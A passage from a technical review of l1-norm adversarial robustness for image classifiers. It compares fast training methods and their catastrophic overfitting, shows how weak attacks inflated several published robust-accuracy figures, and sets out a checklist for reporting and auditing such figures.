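| Maini and colleagues, l1 only | 5 to 20, drawn at each step | Below 8% robust accuracy |
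| SLIDE, Croce and Hein | 154 | No collapse, about 50% |
| SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh | About 15 to 610, drawn for each attack | 66.6% under SLIDE and EAD, at a budget of 7.8 |
| l1-APGD, Croce and Hein | 154 at first, then adapted | No collapse, 60.3% under l1-AutoAttack |

All three runs that failed used steps of at most 31 coordinates, while each of the other runs could move at least 154 in some steps. The fourth run had a fixed k and did not collapse, so a fixed k is not enough to cause the problem. This favours the second explanation, although the runs also differed in budget, number of steps and the attacks used for evaluation.

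Maini and colleagues' random k failed, but this does not rule out the first explanation, because they drew a new k at every step and the draws averaged out. Over 50 steps, the attack makes about 625 selections per image, and the total rarely differs from that by more than a tenth. The perturbations may therefore have been almost as uniform as with a fixed k. Tramèr and Boneh made one draw per attack, so their attacks varied much more.

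Top-k steps are not always harmful. l1-APGD also takes them, and when it runs for only ten iterations, it can adjust k after each one. If its best point always changed exactly k coordinates, k would fall from 154 to about 30 in four adjustments, so a single run would include both fairly dense and sparse steps.

### Training with a Euclidean step

Jiang and colleagues designed a single-step method, Fast-EG-l1, that does not select coordinates at all. Its update is

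δ ← P(δ + α · g/‖g‖₂),

where g is again the gradient and P projects onto an l1 ball. The step is the steepest ascent step for l2, which moves every coordinate, and the projection then removes the smallest changes. They set the step size α to the square root of ε and train with twice the budget used for evaluation.

The number of coordinates still changed after the projection depends on the gradient. Suppose the attack starts from the original CIFAR-10 image, the gradient entries follow a normal distribution and no coordinate reaches the edge of the box. At ε = 12, the step has a Euclidean length of 3.46, and projecting it onto an l1 ball of radius 24 leaves about 770 coordinates changed. A radius of 12 would leave about 430. A gradient concentrated on fewer coordinates would produce a sparser perturbation.

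The next table gives robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack, followed by training time in hours. The two simplest methods are FGSM-RS, which takes one step from a random start, and N-FGSM, which adds noise before its single step. NuAT also takes a single step but adds a penalty to the training loss.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
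| l1-APGD | 55.77 (2.58 h) | 42.18 (2.58 h) | not run |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27 (0.67 h) | 38.03 (0.67 h) | 46.74 (22.11 h) |
| NuAT | 48.35 (1.01 h) | 36.46 (1.05 h) | 45.82 (29.18 h) |
| N-FGSM | 44.21 (0.65 h) | 35.79 (0.66 h) | 30.28 (23.53 h) |
| FGSM-RS | 36.29 (0.76 h) | 33.23 (0.71 h) | 36.64 (22.12 h) |

Fast-EG-l1 was the most robust of the fast methods on all three datasets, but its lead over NuAT was less than two points on each. Training with l1-APGD was 5.5 points better than Fast-EG-l1 on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points better on CIFAR-100, but took almost four times as long. Fast-EG-l1 is a good choice when training time is the main limit, but it does not replace training with a stronger multi-step attack.

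None of these accuracies is close to zero, so the table does not show which methods collapsed during training. The 55.77% for l1-APGD is below the 60.3% that Croce and Hein reached with the same training attack and budget. They trained for 100 epochs with softplus, a smooth activation function. Choices like these could explain a gap of this size, so it is safer to compare methods within one study.

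The training budget turned out to matter a great deal. The table shows its effect on CIFAR-10 when the evaluation budget stayed at 12.

| Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.70 | 38.15 |
| 18 | 78.35 | 48.85 |
| 24 | 76.14 | 50.27 |
| 30 | 72.77 | 49.63 |
| 36 | 70.05 | 48.10 |

At training budgets of 18 and above, accuracy on unaltered images falls as the budget grows, as usually happens when training on larger perturbations. The row for 12 breaks this pattern and is the worst in both columns. Training may have become unstable at that budget, in which case the Euclidean step alone does not explain the method's stability. A larger budget also lets more coordinates stay nonzero after the projection, so this result is compatible with the view that the model needs denser perturbations.

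### Training against several norms

Maini et al. and Liu et al. both got their best l1 robustness by training on several norms at once. The other norms may help by supplying the dense perturbations that a sparse l1 attack leaves out.

A perturbation that divides an l1 budget of 12 equally over n coordinates has an l2 norm of 12/√n and changes each coordinate by 12/n. It fits within an l2 budget of 0.5 when n is at least 576, and within an l-infinity budget of 8/255 when n is at least 383. Good training against either norm should also protect the model against these spread-out l1 perturbations, even if the l1 attack never finds them.

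Croce and Hein's results with l1-AutoAttack at a budget of 12 fit this account. The second and third classifiers in the table are by Maini and colleagues.

| Training perturbations | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| l1 only, with l1-APGD | 87.1 | 60.3 |
| Three norms, all attacks together (AVG) | 84.6 | 46.8 |
| Three norms, combined at each step (MSD) | 82.1 | 46.5 |
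| Three norms, Madaan and colleagues | 82.0 | 51.9 |

AVG is the most useful comparison. Training on separate l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks with AVG reached 46.8%, whereas Maini and colleagues got less than 8% by training on l1 alone. This does not prove that the density of the added l2 and l-infinity perturbations was the reason, because extra training examples of any kind might have made it harder for the model to exploit one attack's weakness.

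*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models* (2021) compares training times for methods that train against all three norms. MAX, which runs every attack and trains on the one with the highest loss, takes nearly three times as long as training against one norm. MSD takes about twice as long. At each iteration, it uses a single gradient to try a step for each norm and keeps the best step. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which Madaan and colleagues introduced, picks one norm at random for each batch and takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training. *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of Lp Threat Models* also aims to avoid the heavy computation of multi-step attacks.

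These l1-AutoAttack results date from 2021, but Shirian and colleagues still used two of the models in October 2026. Of the 30 classifiers that Scionis and colleagues used in July 2026, only one was trained on l1 alone.

### Poor locations and fixed sizes

Recent work on other norms suggests two more explanations. The first is that the attack changes poorly chosen coordinates. Single-step training against l0 attacks, which limit the number of changed coordinates, also suffered catastrophic overfitting, and Zhong and colleagues traced it to this cause. A later version of their study, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (2025), reports that methods designed for other norms did not properly solve the problem, but that varying the attack budget could partly mitigate it.

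The choice of which coordinates to perturb could matter for l1 too. An attack that moves 31 coordinates depends heavily on the gradient ranking the right ones first. Moving 154 makes the step more likely to include some that matter. But the l0 result may not fully apply to l1, because Zhong and colleagues also found that the loss is more rugged in l0 training than in l1 training.

The other explanation concerns the size of the perturbations. *SORA* (Teymourian and Moslemi, 2026) analyses the collapse of single-step training as "epsilon overfitting", in which the model adapts to perturbations of a fixed magnitude. Their summary lists further experiments on Euclidean attacks and vision transformers, but none on l1.

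SLIDE also moves each selected coordinate by a fixed amount. With γ = 3.06, that amount is about 0.1 when k is 31, but only 0.02 when k is 154. If Croce and Hein kept γ the same in their successful run at 5%, they changed both the number of coordinates moved and the size of each movement, so we can't tell from that run which change prevented the collapse.

### Telling the explanations apart

Some tests need only the collapsed classifier, and others require new training runs. The table shows what the two main explanations predict.

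| Test | If the model needs variety | If the model needs dense perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the collapsed classifier with SLIDE at k = 3 and k = 307 | Both work better than k = 31 | Only k = 307 works better |
| Measure the effective support of successful l1-APGD perturbations | Some are sparser than SLIDE's and some are denser | Nearly all are denser |
| Train with k between 5 and 31, drawn once per image | Less risk of collapse | Collapse |

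For the first test, the evaluator should adjust the step size for each k. Otherwise, the attack with k = 3 could fail only because its steps are too large.

One can test the effect of size by keeping k at 31 and drawing the movement per coordinate at random for each image, for example between 0.02 and 0.2. At 0.02, a step has an l1 norm of 0.62, so the attack needs at least 20 steps to use the full budget of 12, and every run in the comparison should have at least that many. If varying the movement prevents the collapse, k cannot be the whole explanation.

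To test whether the choice of coordinates matters, one could train a model on an attack in which l1-APGD chooses 31 coordinates for each image and SLIDE's equal steps set how far they move. If the model stays robust, SLIDE's choice of coordinates was probably the problem. One would also need a separate run of ordinary SLIDE with the exact projection, because Croce and Hein changed the projection, the step size and k when they replaced SLIDE with l1-APGD.

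Every setting needs several training runs with different random seeds. The collapse is abrupt, so a single run may avoid it by chance or end before it happens.

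## Reading and reporting an l1 robustness figure

A published robust accuracy depends on how robust the model is and how many adversarial examples the attack missed. Croce and Hein ran l1-AutoAttack, their fixed ensemble of four attacks, on models with published l1 figures and showed how much the missed examples can affect the figure.

### Five published figures, remeasured

The five figures come from four papers. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduced RoCL, which pre-trains a network without labels on images altered to make the network confuse one photograph with another. *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2020) introduced AMOC, a similar method that also stores features from earlier batches. Both methods train only on l-infinity perturbations, and l1 attacks were used to test whether the robustness carried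 over. The other three classifiers, trained against three norms, are AVG and MSD from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* and one from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan and colleagues, 2020).

The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 12. Croce and Hein measured the SLIDE and l1-AutoAttack columns on 1,000 images. They ran SLIDE once, for 100 iterations. The last column is the reported figure minus the l1-AutoAttack figure.

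| Classifier | Reported | SLIDE | l1-AutoAttack | Fall from reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL (retrained) | 81.18 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 66.1 |
| AMOC | 59.63 | 18.2 | 7.6 | 52.0 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0 | 56.1 | 51.9 | 3.1 |
| AVG | 54.0 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 7.2 |
| MSD | 53.0 | 53.2 | 46.5 | 6.5 |

A single run of SLIDE, an attack available since 2019, accounts for 56 of the 66 points of accuracy that RoCL lost and 41 of the 52 that AMOC lost, the two largest falls. For the other three classifiers, SLIDE gives almost the same accuracy as the original papers reported, so nearly all of the fall comes from l1-AutoAttack being stronger than SLIDE.

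Different evaluation settings can also cause a gap like this, but the settings match for AVG and MSD. Maini and colleagues scaled coordinates from 0 to 1, used a budget of 12 and attacked the first 1,000 test images with ten restarts. The gap arises because their l1 attacks were weaker. On AVG, one run of l1-APGD gives 50.4%, five runs give 48.9%, and adding five runs with a second loss gives 46.8%.

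Madaan and colleagues' paper wrongly gives the budget for the 55.0% figure as 2000/255, about 7.8. They told Croce and Hein that it was 12. A careful reader might have suspected the error, because l1-AutoAttack leaves the model at 60.6% at a budget of 8. If the published budget were right, the original attack would have beaten l1-AutoAttack by more than five points, even though it does no better than SLIDE at a budget of 12.

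Croce and Hein took the 59.63% for AMOC from an early version of the AMOC paper. A later version reports the fine-tuned model's accuracy under two l1 attacks, each with 50 iterations and a budget of 12, as 59.85% under PGD and 27.82% under SLIDE. The earlier figure therefore probably came from PGD, and a weak attack explains most of the gap.

RoCL is the least certain case. Kim and colleagues could not share their models for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein retrained one with the published code. The new model matched the original's robust accuracy under the original evaluation code, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 81.9% instead of 91.34%. That nine-point difference is small beside the 66-point fall. The budgets do not explain the fall either, since Kim and colleagues list results at 7.84 and 12, the usual values on the 0-to-1 scale.

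### Warning signs in a paper's own tables

Kim and colleagues' published results already contained signs of a weak l1 attack. One sign is that their undefended ResNet-18 kept 28.47% accuracy at a budget of 7.84 and 15.56% at 12. At a budget of about 7.84, Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE attack had reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 model to 0.2% accuracy. An attack that leaves an undefended model with 15% accuracy at 12 is missing adversarial examples that other attacks find easily, and it will probably miss more on a defended model.

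The small effect of the budget is also suspicious. When the budget rose from 7.84 to 12, the accuracy of the best RoCL model fell by only 1.9 points, from 83.08% to 81.18%, while that of an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the same table fell by 11 points. Under l1-AutoAttack, the retrained RoCL model lost 15 points between budgets of 8 and 12. A nearly flat curve suggests that the attack is not using the extra budget well, although a curve can also flatten near zero accuracy because few correctly classified images remain.

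Accuracy also varied erratically between architectures. RoCL followed by adversarial training scored 56.07% on ResNet-18 and 79.22% on ResNet-50. With an extra self-supervised loss during fine-tuning, ResNet-18 scored higher, at 81.18% against 64.56% for ResNet-50. Real differences in robustness could cause such swings, but so could an attack that fails unpredictably. Neither explanation should be accepted without results from a second attack.

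### How a weak attack changes a ranking

Attacks can miss different shares of images on different models, so reported figures can rank defences wrongly as well as being too high. Of the five remeasured classifiers, RoCL and AMOC had the two highest reported figures but have the two lowest under l1-AutoAttack. Someone choosing a defence from the published figures would have picked a classifier trained without l1 perturbations over three trained with them.

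Those figures came from different papers that used different attacks, but rankings can also change within one paper. Maini and colleagues attacked six CIFAR-10 classifiers with their l1 PGD and two gradient-free attacks. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Training | l1 PGD alone | All three l1 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| l1 only | 69.1 | 7.9 |
| AVG | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| MSD | 53.4 | 53.0 |
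| l2 only | 49.2 | 46.6 |
| MAX | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| l-infinity only | 16.5 | 16.0 |

The classifier trained only on l1 drops from first place to last, while no other classifier loses more than 2.6 points. The l1-trained classifier had overfitted to the attack used in its training, which is the same kind of PGD as in the first column. Maini and colleagues avoided a misleading ranking by reporting the combined figure.

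A poor setting can have a similar effect even when every model faces the same attack. With k = 3, SLIDE leaves AVG with 71.7% robust accuracy and Madaan and colleagues' classifier with 61.9%. With k = 31, the order reverses, to 53.8% and 56.1%, and l1-AutoAttack gives the same order, at 46.8% and 51.9%. The k = 3 setting misses far more adversarial examples on AVG than on the other model.

In Xu and colleagues' results, the fine-tuned AMOC model ranks first of six under l1 PGD but third under SLIDE, behind its own pre-trained version (31.92%) and TRADES, an established adversarial training method. The 0.02-point gap to TRADES is negligible, but fine-tuning seems to raise AMOC's l1 robustness by 1.4 points under l1 PGD and lower it by 4.1 points under SLIDE.

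Weak attacks are an even bigger problem when researchers use them to choose which model to publish, because they may then choose a model that only masks its gradients. When Maini and colleagues searched for training settings on MNIST, nearly all their models kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks. After they added the gradient-free Pointwise Attack, only 10% of the MAX settings gave more than 40% accuracy. A search that used only gradient attacks could easily have selected one of the other 90%.

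### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack would give a slightly different robust accuracy on another set of test images. If a fraction p of n randomly chosen images survive, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the value for all images of that kind. The table gives this range in percentage points.

| Images | Robust accuracy 10% | Robust accuracy 50% |
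|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±4.2 | ±6.9 |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 | ±3.1 |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 | ±1.0 |

The range widens to ±4.4 points for the difference between two figures near 50%, each from its own 1,000 images, because both contribute error. Sampling error could therefore account for the whole 3.1-point fall for Madaan and colleagues' classifier if the two evaluations used different images, but not for the 6.5- and 7.2-point falls for MSD and AVG or the larger falls for AMOC and RoCL.

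A range of ±3.1 points around a robust accuracy describes how much the same attack's result would vary on other samples of images. It does not include the error from adversarial examples that the attack misses, which can only make the figure too high. Running a weak attack on all 10,000 test images would narrow the range but would not reduce this error.

Sampling error also doesn't include the randomness of training, so showing that one training method beats another requires several training runs of each. Xu and colleagues repeated pre-training five times for some of their l-infinity comparisons, but their l1 table gives a single figure per model.

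### Comparing attacks on the same images

Two attacks on the same model and images share most of the sampling error, because a hard image tends to resist both. The comparison then depends only on the images where the attacks disagree. If attack B breaks b images that A missed, and A breaks c images that B missed, the difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

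Suppose that 530 of 1,000 images survive attack A and 500 survive attack B. Treated as separate samples, the difference is 3.0 ± 4.4 points, which is inconclusive. If 40 images survive A but not B, and 10 survive B but not A, the paired calculation gives 3.0 ± 1.4, so B is very probably the stronger attack on this kind of image. If those counts are 215 and 185, the result is 3.0 ± 3.9, which is still inconclusive. Both cases have the same two robust accuracies, so a reader can make the paired calculation only if the paper publishes the result for each image.

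The same formula can compare two defences, where b is the number of images that only the first model classifies correctly under attack and c is the number that only the second does. Under l1-AutoAttack, AVG and the classifier from Madaan and colleagues differ by 5.1 points, slightly more than the unpaired range of ±4.4. If the models disagreed on 200 images, the paired range would be ±2.8.

Showing that a published bound was too high on a particular set of images doesn't require statistics. If the set has 1,000 images and a new attack breaks 20 that the old evaluation counted as robust, robust accuracy on the set is at least two points lower than the paper reported. This only works if both evaluations used the same model, and comparing accuracy on unaltered images is a quick check. AVG has 84.6% in both the original paper and Croce and Hein's, but MSD has 81.1% in one and 82.1% in the other,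 so the released MSD model or the images may differ slightly from those in the original paper.

### What to report

The table lists what another researcher needs to interpret an l1 figure and repeat the evaluation.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel scale | The range of each coordinate, and whether the attack measures changes before or after normalisation | 12 on the 0-to-1 scale is 3,060 on the 0-to-255 scale |
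| Budget | Epsilon, with results for at least one other value | A second value shows whether the attack uses the extra budget |
| Images | How many, how chosen, and accuracy before the attack | Others can calculate the sampling error and check that they have the same model |
| Projection | Exact, or l1 projection followed by clipping | Clipping can waste budget |
| k and step size | k as a count, the l1 length of the step, and any rule that changes them | Either number alone leaves the movement per coordinate unknown |
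| Steps and restarts | Iterations per run, number of runs and type of starting point | More computation can lower the figure |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, a margin loss or a targeted loss | Attacks with different losses break different images |
| Independent attacks | The figure for each attack and for all combined, including one without gradients | A large disagreement can reveal gradient masking |
| Undefended model | Its accuracy under the same attack | It should be close to zero at the usual budgets |
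| Results per image | A file listing which attacks broke each image | It allows paired comparisons and combined bounds |

It is easy to get the budget wrong when a classifier normalises its inputs. Many classifiers subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, often about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the attack applies a budget of 12 after that division, the change to the original image has an l1 norm of only about 3. The reported robustness will then look misleadingly high, even if every other setting in the paper is correct.

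For l1-AutoAttack, the name and software version cover the projection, k, step size, iterations, restarts and losses, as long as nobody has changed the defaults. A report on AVG could then be as short as this:

> On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with coordinates from 0 to 1 and an l1 budget of 12, accuracy is 84.6% without an attack and 46.8% under l1-AutoAttack (sampling error ±3.1 points). When each attack is run separately, accuracy is 48.9% under l1-APGD with cross-entropy, 47.5% under l1-APGD with the targeted loss, 59.5% under FAB and 68.4% under l1-Square. At a budget of 8, accuracy under l1-AutoAttack is 60.3%.

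All the figures in this example come from Croce and Hein's results. A complete report would add the software version, the undefended model's accuracy and a link to the per-image results.

### Auditing one figure

The later version of Xu and colleagues' paper gives enough detail for a worked example. They claim that the fine-tuned AMOC model keeps 59.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l1 PGD.

| Item | What the paper gives | Assessment |
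|---|---|---|
| Pixel scale | Not stated for l1, but the l-infinity budget is 8/255 | Probably 0 to 1 |
| Budget | 12 | Clear, but there is no second l1 budget |
| Images | A test set of 10,000, and 82.76% accuracy before the attack | The two decimal places suggest that they used the full set |
| Projection | Not stated, though the attacks come from the Foolbox library | A reader has to find the right version of the code |
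| k and step size | A relative step size of 0.05, no k | The step is 0.6 if it is relative to the budget |
| Steps and restarts | 50 steps, restarts not stated | Probably one run |
| Loss | Not stated | A reader has to check the code |
| Independent attacks | SLIDE, which gives 27.82% | No gradient-free l1 attack and no combined figure |
| Undefended model | 6.60% under PGD, 3.21% under SLIDE | Both attacks work, but neither reaches zero |
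| Results per image | None in the paper | Paired comparisons are impossible |

The audit rules out 59.85% as an estimate of robustness without any new experiment, because the next column of the same table gives an upper bound 32 points lower. The SLIDE figure is probably too high as well. The attack used half as many steps as Croce and Hein's SLIDE runs, and if k was the usual 31, a step of 0.6 moved each selected coordinate by only 0.019, a fifth as far as in their runs. The paper ran AutoAttack only for l-infinity, although l1-AutoAttack was available by 2022 and this version of the paper cites work from that year.

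The paper's own evidence supports reporting "at most 27.82% at an l1 budget of 12, without a gradient-free check". Croce and Hein measured 18.2% under SLIDE and 7.6% under l1-AutoAttack for an AMOC model, which suggests that even 27.82% was too high, though they may have tested an earlier version of the model.

### Leaderboards

For l-infinity and l2, a reader can often look up a defence on RobustBench, a public leaderboard with a library of downloadable classifiers. It opened in 2020 with rankings for those two norms and for common image corruptions such as blur, but not for l1. The five classifiers that Croce and Hein took from its library had all been trained against l-infinity or l2. Croce and Hein had to collect the multi-norm classifiers from their creators' pages and from OpenReview, a peer-review site.

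There is no shared l1 ranking, so the safest way to compare two defences is to download both models and run the same version of l1-AutoAttack on the same images. If a model has not been released, the only alternative is to retrain it, and RoCL shows that even the official code may not reproduce the published model exactly.
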